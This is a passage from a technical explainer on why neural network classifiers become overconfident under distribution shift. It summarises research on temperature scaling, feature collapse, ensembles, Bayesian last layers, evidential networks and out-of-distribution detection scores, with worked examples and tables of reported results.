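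2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants. Each logit now changes at a steady rate, v_k · x.
3. If one class has a higher rate than all the others, its lead over them grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

A network with one input and two classes shows how quickly this can happen. Let the logit of class A be 2x − 1 and that of class B be 0, and suppose that every training input lay between 0 and 1. The confidence in A is 1/(1 + exp(−(2x − 1))):

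| x | Lead of A over B | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 19 | 99.9999994% |

No training input was greater than 1, so the data don't support near certainty at x = 10. The network is confident there only because it extends a straight line beyond the training inputs.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the network must be piecewise linear, which includes convolutional networks with ReLUs but excludes transformers because of their attention layers. Second, no two classes may have identical rates v_k in the same region. If the logit of A were 2·max(0, x) − 1, for example, both logits would be constant for negative x, and confidence in B would stay at 73% however negative x became. Hein and colleagues consider identical rates very unlikely in a normally trained network. Third, inputs must be able to grow without limit. A payment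 amount can far exceed its range in the training data, but a pixel has a maximum brightness.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) supports this account of what happens far from the data. It found that the outputs of very large ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach straight lines along every direction from the origin.

Hein and colleagues tested how far an input has to move by multiplying images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident about them. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the multiplied images had pixels brighter than the maximum, so the researchers also moved every pixel back into the permitted range. Each network was still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the resulting images. The theorem does not strictly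 apply to images, but its method of finding high-confidence inputs still works on them.

Not all classifiers behave this way. The same paper proves that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples, gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from the training data.

Hein and colleagues also tried to train ordinary networks to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. They added noise images to the training data, searched around each one for the version that received the highest confidence, and penalised that confidence. The table shows a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence, which can't fall below 10% because there are ten classes.

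| Images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100, objects from other classes | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |

The extra training removed almost all the unwarranted confidence about noise without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it made no difference to confidence about images from CIFAR-100 or images of classrooms. Drift normally produces realistic images rather than noise, so a network that passes a test on noise may still be overconfident after conditions change.

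### How training adds overconfidence on familiar inputs

Networks can also be overconfident about inputs from the training distribution, because cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic loss, keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in answers that are already correct. With two classes, if the correct class's logit is 2 higher than the other's, its probability is 88% and the loss is 0.127. If the gap grows to 4, the probability rises to 98.2% and the loss falls to 0.018. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by any number above one lowers the training loss further.

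A larger lead increases the loss on each new input the network gets wrong. Suppose that a network is right about all its training examples but only 90% of new ones, and that the winning class always has the same lead. Average loss on new inputs is lowest at a lead of log 9, or about 2.2, which gives 90% confidence. Training keeps increasing the lead because the network makes no errors on the training examples. At a lead of 5, confidence is 99.3% and the average loss on new inputs has risen from 0.33 to 0.51, while accuracy is unchanged.

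Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Late in training, the loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Expected calibration error (ECE) also increased with the network's depth and width, and it decreased when training penalized large weights more strongly. Calibration kept improving well past the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone will tend to choose a network that is too confident. These are correlations, and Guo and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause.

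### Temperature scaling

Since the excess confidence comes largely from logits that are too big, one can reduce it by dividing them all by the same number. This is temperature scaling, and the number T is the temperature:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's answers and accuracy do not change. To fit T, a developer keeps the network's weights fixed and finds the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples not used for training. This takes a fraction of a second because T is a single number.

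Guo and colleagues measured ECE before and after:

| Network and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| 5-layer LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Text network, news articles in 20 categories | 8.0% | 4.1% |

A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers, raised the first network's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small calibration set. Fitting one number was enough in most of these tests because the miscalibration was mainly a matter of scale.

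However, Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to fit T come from the same distribution as later inputs. In the earlier example, the network has a lead of 5 and is right 90% of the time. The fitted temperature of 5/2.2, or about 2.3, lowers its confidence to the correct 90%. If a new camera cuts accuracy to 70% without changing the lead, the right temperature is about 5.9, but the old temperature still gives 90% confidence. Finding the new temperature requires labelled images from the new camera.

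Even with those labels, a single temperature may not fit all the data. If half the images come from each camera, overall accuracy is 80%, and a temperature of 3.6 gives every answer a confidence of 80%. The ECE is then zero, although confidence is ten points too low for the old camera and ten points too high for the new one. A single temperature also could not correct for the changes in class frequencies that Godau and colleagues tested.

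The theorem also holds after temperature scaling. With T = 2, confidence in the one-dimensional example drops from 99.3% to 92.4% at x = 3, but is still 99.99% at x = 10.

### Feature collapse

The last layer of a network computes the logits from features, the numbers that the previous layer outputs. In feature collapse, an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, so both get the same logits and the same confidence. This can happen even when neither input is unusually large. For example, a network that classified stars and moons only by their location could produce the same features for a car in the top right corner as for a star there.

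*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) attributes feature collapse to the fact that classifiers can learn to discard much of their input. Cross-entropy rewards features that separate the known classes but doesn't reward preserving other differences. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links the problem to neural collapse, in which a network maps all inputs of one class to nearly identical features. A network that maps very different cats to almost the same point is insensitive to many differences between images, possibly including those between a cat and a fox.

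Once features have collapsed, so that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share the same features, no method that uses only those features can tell the inputs apart. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains this for networks that replace the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model that is confident only near its training data. The Gaussian process measures nearness between features, so it is also confident about an unfamiliar input whose features match those of the training data.

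*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a check for collapse. The check fits a density to the features of familiar inputs, so that the density is high where those features are common, and then compares the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A collapsed input has the same features as some familiar input, and therefore the same density, so if the two ranges of densities do not overlap, none of the tested inputs has collapsed. In the paper's demonstration, the ranges overlapped for an ordinary network but not for one trained with a constraint that aims to keep the distance between two inputs' features roughly proportional to the distance between the inputs. However, the check needs a sample of unfamiliar inputs, and drift may bring inputs unlike those in the sample.

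### Evidence that outputs become more cautious

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network's outputs often move towards one constant prediction as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that is the share of each class in the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes. The finding challenges the view that networks are generally erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

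They tested networks on eight datasets, including distorted photographs, sketches and product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar the shifted data were, they trained a small separate model to distinguish the shifted data from the training data. The better that model could tell the two apart, the closer the main network's outputs were to the constant, on average. The pattern held for convolutional networks and a language model, and for three loss functions.

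Kang and colleagues traced the effect through networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Features of familiar inputs lie mostly in the few directions that the weights amplify, and features of unfamiliar inputs do so less. The signal from an unfamiliar input therefore shrinks in the later layers, until the biases largely determine the output. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, so that only the biases remained, the output was close to the constant prediction.

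This is compatible with the theorem, which lets inputs grow without limit, because Kang and colleagues studied inputs of limited size. Their mathematical analysis assumes inputs no more than one unit from the origin. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every logit. A familiar image might give the winning class a logit lead of 5, or 99.3% confidence, while an unfamiliar image of the same brightness gives a lead of only 0.5, or 62%. Multiplying the unfamiliar image by ten raises its lead to 5, and further scaling brings its confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

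Hein and colleagues' results show that the move towards the constant can be far from complete. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% confidence on its own test images and between 73.8% and 80.0% on the other photographs, still far above 10%. It was also more confident about random noise than about classrooms, although noise surely looks less like CIFAR-10. An average can also hide inputs that have collapsed onto a known class. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and say they cannot yet specify when the pattern will hold.

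The constant prediction can also be confident. In the earlier scan example, 10% of patients were ill, so the best prediction without looking at a scan is a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. A network that reverted fully to this constant would classify each patient with a strange-looking scan as healthy with 90% confidence.

Developers can use this pattern by choosing a training goal whose best constant prediction is safe. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, naming a class without looking at the image gives an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. As images became less familiar, these networks declined more often, and their average reward rose further above that of standard classifiers,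 which almost never declined.

### Measurements on newer networks

The type of network also affects how far confidence exceeds accuracy after a shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Calibration generally worsened as image distortions became stronger, but more slowly for the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, two designs without convolutions. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones of the same family on ordinary images, but in most families they were better calibrated on strongly distorted images.

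The amount of pretraining did not explain the differences between families. When the researchers increased the pretraining data of one BiT network from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its expected calibration error after temperature scaling stayed at 1.85%. They suggest that architecture is a major cause of the differences.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) had already reported the same for Vision Transformers. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. On the re-collected ImageNet photographs of Recht and colleagues, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by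 1.6 to 5.1 points for older ones.

A falling ECE does not mean that the newer networks registered the shift correctly. Their confidence still rose relative to their accuracy, and this cancelled part of the initial underconfidence. For example, suppose that a network is 86% accurate with an average confidence of 77%, and that a shift lowers these figures to 76% and 74%. The gap narrows from nine points to two, even though accuracy has fallen by ten points and confidence by only three. (Recalibrating on ordinary images removes this margin, and Hekler and colleagues found that under severe shift it can leave calibration worse than no correction.)

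The advantage also disappeared on medical images. When Hekler and colleagues trained networks further on photographs of skin lesions and then distorted the test images, calibration error rose along with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from the training method, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than from the architecture. This appears to conflict with the BiT result, but that experiment varied only the amount of pretraining within one family. The newer networks differ from older ones in architecture, pretraining method and data augmentation, and Hekler and colleagues did not test these separately.

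Vision-language models show a similar contrast between web images and medical ones. A model such as CLIP learns from images paired with text. To classify an image, it scores the image against a short text for each class and applies softmax to the scores, so it too can only compare the classes on its list. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 3.9% on four shifted versions of ImageNet for a model with no further training, and 2.0% after adjusting the text with its own method. But ECE varies widely between subjects. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the ECE of a model without further training ranged from 1.6% on a dataset of everyday objects to 9.1% on satellite images.

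*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general and medical models on retinal photographs, tissue samples and chest X-rays. Calibration usually got worse when the images came from a different dataset. The study also ranked seven calibration options, including no correction, on the original data and again on the new data. Across 30 such comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, and none of the rankings carried over to a statistically significant degree. A hospital therefore can't assume that the method that calibrates best on its existing images will still be the best when the images change.

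Some vision-language models write out their reasoning and then state their confidence in words. This stated confidence can be just as misleading as a softmax probability. *VL-Calibration* (2026) examined 1,000 answers from such models and found that the main source of confident errors was visual hallucination, in which the model describes something that is not in the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence depended too little on the reasoning before it. A model could write that it should recheck its work, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence. Training meant to improve calibration sometimes weakened this dependence further, and ECE did not reveal the problem.

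## What ensembles and Bayesian methods add

A single network gives one set of probabilities for each input, which doesn't show whether another network trained on the same data would give a different answer. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, whose scores were almost the same on ordinary photographs but varied widely on pixelated ones. Ensembles and Bayesian methods use such differences by averaging the probabilities of several models that all fit the training data.

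Suppose three networks classify an image as a cat or a dog. Two assign 90% probability to cat, and the third assigns 90% to dog. The average probability of cat is (90 + 90 + 10)/3, or about 63%. If all three had assigned 90% to cat, the average would have been 90%. The ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower only when they predict different classes.

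Bayesian methods derive the average from probability theory. A prior p(w) gives the plausibility of each setting of the weights w before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D into a posterior p(w|D), which is proportional to p(w) times the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the training labels. The prediction is the average over all possible weights, weighted by the posterior:

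p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network, so most methods take a plain average over M sampled settings of the weights instead:

p(y|x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m p(y|x, w_m)

### Where the different models come from

A deep ensemble is a set of separate networks. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which every member trains on the whole dataset. The members differ only because their starting weights and the order of their training examples are random. Ten members need ten times the computation and storage of one network, both in training and in use.

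Monte Carlo dropout creates an ensemble from one network. During training, dropout sets a random share of a layer's features to zero at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times, and averages the results. This saves storage because only one network is kept, but each prediction still takes many passes.

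Variational inference replaces each weight with a normal distribution. Training adjusts each distribution's mean and standard deviation, rewarding distributions that predict the labels well and penalising those that stray far from the prior. To make a prediction, the program draws several sets of weights and averages the network's outputs. The network needs about twice the usual storage and is harder to train.

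The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It treats the trained weights as the mean of a normal distribution and calculates the spread from the curvature of the loss. If a small change in a weight raises the loss sharply, the data determine that weight well and its variance is small. Calculating this for every weight takes a lot of computation, so a common shortcut applies the method to the last layer only and keeps the features fixed.

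Distance-aware networks need only one network and one forward pass. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which is confident only near its training data. SNGP also limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs, which helps prevent the feature collapse described earlier.

### Disagreement and shared doubt

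An average of 50% can mean that the members contradict each other or that they all consider the case a toss-up. Entropy can separate these. The entropy of a set of probabilities, in bits, is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

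For two members and two classes:

| | One says 99%, the other 1% | Both say 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability | 50% | 50% |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| Disagreement | 0.92 bits | 0 bits |

Many researchers treat the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. If so, more training data should reduce the disagreement, because it would show which member is wrong, but not the average entropy. However, the split only describes the ensemble's current members. If they have all learned the same shortcut, their disagreement is zero even though better data would change their answer.

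### The 2019 comparison

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first major comparison of these methods under distribution shift. It covered an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of 10 networks, and variational inference. It also covered dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer.

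For images, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and distorted the test photographs with 16 kinds of corruption at 5 intensities, giving 80 shifted test sets for each collection. For text, they trained on messages from 10 of 20 newsgroups and tested on the other 10 and on sentences from an unrelated collection. For advertising, they used 37 million records from the company Criteo to predict whether somebody clicks on an advert. They replaced a growing share of the categorical values in these records with random ones, which roughly imitates product or website codes going out of use.

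Each cell below gives the median and then the upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the shifted test sets, as reported in the paper's appendix.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% / 28.8% | 10.2% / 16.4% | 9.7% / 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% / 18.0% | 7.2% / 12.9% | 11.3% / 14.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% / 17.4% | 4.3% / 10.9% | 8.5% / 11.6% |
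| Ensemble of 10 | 3.7% / 11.0% | 3.2% / 5.3% | 10.0% / 14.1% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% / 18.7% | not tested | 25.4% / 25.4% |
| Dropout, last layer | 13.6% / 29.2% | 7.1% / 12.3% | 10.0% / 13.6% |
| Variational, last layer | 13.5% / 27.5% | 10.6% / 14.8% | 12.7% / 16.2% |

Temperature scaling worked well under mild shift and failed as the shift grew. Its lower quartile on CIFAR-10 was 2.2%, better than the ensemble's 3.1%, but its upper quartile was 18.0%. On the advertising data, it was worse than no correction.

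The ensemble had the highest accuracy on distorted images and by far the lowest calibration error on the worst of them. Five members gave most of the gain, though 50 did better still. On the text data, only the ensemble was consistently less certain about messages from the new newsgroups than about familiar ones. However, dropout had a slightly lower median calibration error on CIFAR-10. On the advertising data, the ensemble's calibration error was no better than a single network's, although it ranked the adverts better at most levels of shift.

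On CIFAR-10, applying dropout or variational inference to the last layer alone brought little or no improvement, and a last-layer Gaussian process did no better. Unlike SNGP, that Gaussian process model did nothing to preserve distances between inputs, so its result isn't evidence against SNGP.

Full variational inference gave inconsistent results. It had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images of handwritten digits but gave the best probabilities once the images were strongly rotated or moved. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet or with the text network. A ranking of methods on a small, easy dataset may therefore not hold on a larger one.

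Most methods still gave high-confidence answers on wholly unfamiliar data, such as images of letters from the Not-MNIST dataset after training on handwritten digits. In another test, networks trained to identify 10 classes of bacteria from DNA were tested on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. The ensemble did best, but even its answers with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

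### Why more accurate Bayesian averaging can do worse

Dropout and variational inference are crude approximations to the posterior. If they help under shift because they are approximately Bayesian, a more accurate approximation should help more. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approximates the posterior closely.

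On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained network. But on the most strongly pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network. On handwritten digits, one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing when the researchers added fog or changed the brightness, while a deep ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%.

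The paper explains the failure with pixels at the edge of the digit images, which are black, with value 0, in every training image.

1. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero. It has no effect on the training predictions, so the data contain no information about it.
2. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior, and each sampled network has a random value there.
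3. When noise brightens the edge of a new image, every sampled network multiplies the noise by random weights and passes the result on to the next layer.

For example, suppose 100 edge pixels change from 0 to 0.5 and their weights are independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.1. The change adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the neuron's input. These random amounts would cancel out in the average if the model were linear, but they don't in a network with ReLUs, because a ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones.

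Conventional training usually penalises large weights, which pushes any weight that does nothing useful towards zero. Without the penalty, these weights would stay at their random starting values. Because they shrink, the noise at the edge has little effect on a conventional network's output, and the same is true of each member of a deep ensemble.

Black pixels are one case of a broader problem, which arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data. The data then don't determine the corresponding combination of weights. Noise tends to break such regularities, while rotating or moving an image tends to preserve them. Consistent with this, the Bayesian networks handled noise badly and rotation fairly well.

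Izmailov and colleagues partly repaired Bayesian averaging with a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This made it competitive with deep ensembles on many shifts, although it lost to a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. They used small networks because even these took hours on eight processors, and their results concern accuracy rather than calibration. The results still undermine the idea that deep ensembles do well because they closely approximate the Bayesian average.

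### Whether one larger network would do as well

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one member, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals under medium and strong shift.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) came to a different conclusion in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, where they compared an ensemble with a larger single network chosen to match its ordinary performance. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, where lower is better. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network both scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on a re-collected test set. The ensemble and the wider network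 also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original images and 0.76 on the new ones.

Ensembles fell on the same line as single networks in the kind of plot that Miller and colleagues had made, of accuracy before a shift against accuracy after it. Neither combining different architectures nor using Monte Carlo dropout raised accuracy above that line. An ensemble's gain in accuracy after the shift was about what its accuracy before the shift predicted.

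Their most damaging result for the usual explanation concerns disagreement. Members did disagree more on shifted images. But each member was also less certain about those images, and when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images with the same average uncertainty per member, the amount of disagreement was nearly identical. So in these tests disagreement carried little information about the shift that the members' own probabilities did not already contain. The paper therefore advises caution in treating disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. (With exact Bayesian inference, the researchers did find extra disagreement on shifted data, so this is a weakness of ensembles rather than of the theory.)

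All of their shifted images belonged to classes that the networks knew, so the result may not extend to new classes. They still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, because finding a single large network that performs equally well can be hard. A team with a good training procedure can simply run it five times. Designing a larger network may take longer and gain less, as the wider networks of 2019 show.

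### What a Bayesian last layer repairs

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input grows without limit. Ensembles do not remove this problem, because their average confidence in each class approaches the share of members that predict it. If seven of ten members predict class A, confidence in A approaches 70%, and if all ten do, it approaches 100%.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a normal distribution over the last layer's weights keeps confidence below a fixed limit in networks with two classes. Let m be the average lead of one class over the other and v the variance of that lead. Averaging over the weights gives about the same result as replacing the lead with

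z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

Far from the data, m grows in proportion to the size of the input, but so does √v, so z levels off. In the earlier network with one input, A's lead was 2x − 1 and the training inputs lay between 0 and 1. If the weight of 2 has a standard deviation of 1, confidence at x = 10 falls from almost 100% to 95%, and it never exceeds about 96% however large x becomes. A standard deviation of 2 lowers the limit to 83%, but it also lowers confidence at x = 1, within the training range, from 73% to 65%.

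Developers therefore have to choose how wide to make the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues chose a width that kept confidence high on held-out images and low on random noise. The table shows the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 network.

| Images | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 97.1% | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | 62.5% | 54.6% | 45.9% |
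| Photographs of scenes | 74.5% | 66.9% | 57.4% |
| Noise multiplied by 2,000 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% |

Temperature scaling left the network overconfident on enlarged noise, but the Bayesian last layer removed almost all of this overconfidence. This was the easiest test for the Bayesian layer, because the researchers had tuned its prior on noise. On real photographs, much of the change was a general drop in confidence, and the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

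A Laplace approximation over only the last layer can also fail to correct overconfidence. It left a handwritten-digit network 99.9% confident about scaled-up noise, while an approximation over all layers reduced this to 55.6%. The theorem allows such a result because it covers only two classes and does not guarantee that the limit is low. However, the last-layer version increased the time to classify the CIFAR-10 test images only from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the two versions that covered every layer took 100 seconds or more.

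### Evidential networks

Evidential networks are a popular attempt to estimate both kinds of uncertainty with one network in one pass. For each class, the network outputs a positive number instead of a probability. Dividing each number by their total gives the probabilities, and the total is supposed to measure how much evidence supports them. Outputs of 50 and 50 mean strong evidence that the two classes are equally likely, while outputs of 1 and 1 mean no evidence either way.

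Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for many of these methods the ideal output for class k is

1 + ν P(k|x)

where ν is a constant that the developer sets. Suppose that ν is 100 and that 90% of inputs like x belong to class A. The ideal outputs are 91 and 11, whether the training data contained a thousand examples or a million. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, and this measure of it does not. When the researchers trained such networks on larger and larger samples, accuracy rose and the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. An operator could not use it to judge whether collecting more data would help.

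The total can still help recognise unfamiliar inputs, because training makes it large on familiar ones. Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. To estimate real epistemic uncertainty, they propose training several networks on different random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This final network performed close to the best in their tests and needs only one pass per prediction, but the developer has to train all the other networks first.

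### Drift in real sensors

Most of these comparisons used artificial distortions or a switch from one dataset to another. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen and colleagues, 2021) used natural drift. Its data came from an industrial test rig in which 16 sensors measured six gases in 13,910 runs over 36 months, as the sensors aged and outside conditions changed.

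Seven kinds of model were trained on a random half of the data from the first 10 months. These included a small neural network, the same network with Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of 10 such networks, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. All seven were well calibrated on the other half of that data. On data from months 11 to 36, accuracy fell sharply for every model and calibration became much worse.

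The random forest's calibration deteriorated least, followed by the support vector machine's and the deep ensemble's. Jourdan and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble overfit to different details of the training data, so their predictions differ more on drifted data. This explanation fits the forest and the deep ensemble, but a support vector machine is a single model, so averaging cannot be the only thing that helped. The study covers only one dataset and very small networks.

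Averaging has also helped models other than neural networks on weather data. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) compared a single model built from decision trees with an ensemble of ten such models for predicting temperature. On average, the gap between the actual and predicted size of the errors was 3.55 times the predicted size for the single model and still 1.08 times for the ensemble.

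The networks in these comparisons date from 2022 or earlier, and most were individually overconfident, a fault that averaging corrects. Hekler and colleagues found in 2025 that some newer image networks are underconfident on ordinary photographs. An ensemble of those networks would usually be more accurate than its members but no more confident, so its calibration on ordinary photographs would probably be worse than theirs until someone recalibrated it.

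Averaging also cannot reveal concept drift when the inputs look the same as before. In the earlier fraud example, ten networks trained on the old records would all have learned that small late-night purchases are safe. They would therefore agree, with high confidence, that the thieves' purchases are safe.

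## Detecting single inputs from outside the training distribution

Ensembles make a network's own probabilities more cautious. Another approach keeps the network as it is and adds a detector that decides, one input at a time, whether to use the network's answer. The detector gives each input a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, write the rule as

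G(x) = 1 (out-of-distribution) if S(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise

If the score reaches the threshold, the system declines to answer or refers the case to a person.

Most research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection concerns inputs from classes absent from the training data, such as a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier. Near-OOD inputs, such as an unseen breed of dog, resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs do not. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution if the network was trained to recognize dogs, because "dog" is still the right answer.

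### Four scores

The four scores below need only a trained classifier and, in two cases, its training data. A higher score means a less familiar input.

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, with its sign reversed:

S(x) = −max_k p_k

A network should be less confident about an input that fits none of its classes, but it often isn't, because softmax only compares the known classes.

The energy score uses the logits before softmax discards their overall level:

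S(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.4, while logits of −8, −9 and −10 give 7.6. Softmax confidence is 67% for both inputs, but the second input's higher energy marks it as far less familiar. However, adding the same number to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so minimizing the loss does not directly lower the energy of familiar inputs.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features h(x) from the layer before the logits. From the training data, the developer calculates the mean μ_c of the features for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that variation:

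S(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An input that differs from the mean by 3 in only the first feature scores 1, because such differences are common, whereas one that differs by 3 in only the second scores 36.

This treats every class as a cloud of the same oval shape. The nearest-neighbour score drops that assumption:

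S(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x₍ₖ₎)‖

Here x₍ₖ₎ is the training input whose features are k-th closest to the test input's. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first makes the score less sensitive to one odd training example. The detector has to store and search the training features, which takes more memory than storing a few means and a matrix.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random familiar one. AUROC covers all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Other researchers set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted. Both figures are called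 FPR@95, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable. An operator who has no OOD examples can set only the second kind of threshold.

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs with a false-alarm rate of 20%. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.96, which sounds excellent. Now suppose that 1% of inputs are OOD. Among 10,000 inputs:

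| | OOD | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 1,980 |

Only 95 of the 2,075 alarms (4.6%) are correct, and familiar inputs trigger the rest. Staff who check every alarm look at a fifth of all inputs. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%.

The number of alarms is not very informative either, because doubling the share of OOD inputs to 2% would raise it only from 2,075 to 2,150. Tests on whole batches pool many scores to detect changes this small.

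### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better formula will not fix these scores. Feature distances measure whether an input has unusual features, and logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained only to tell its own classes apart need not learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

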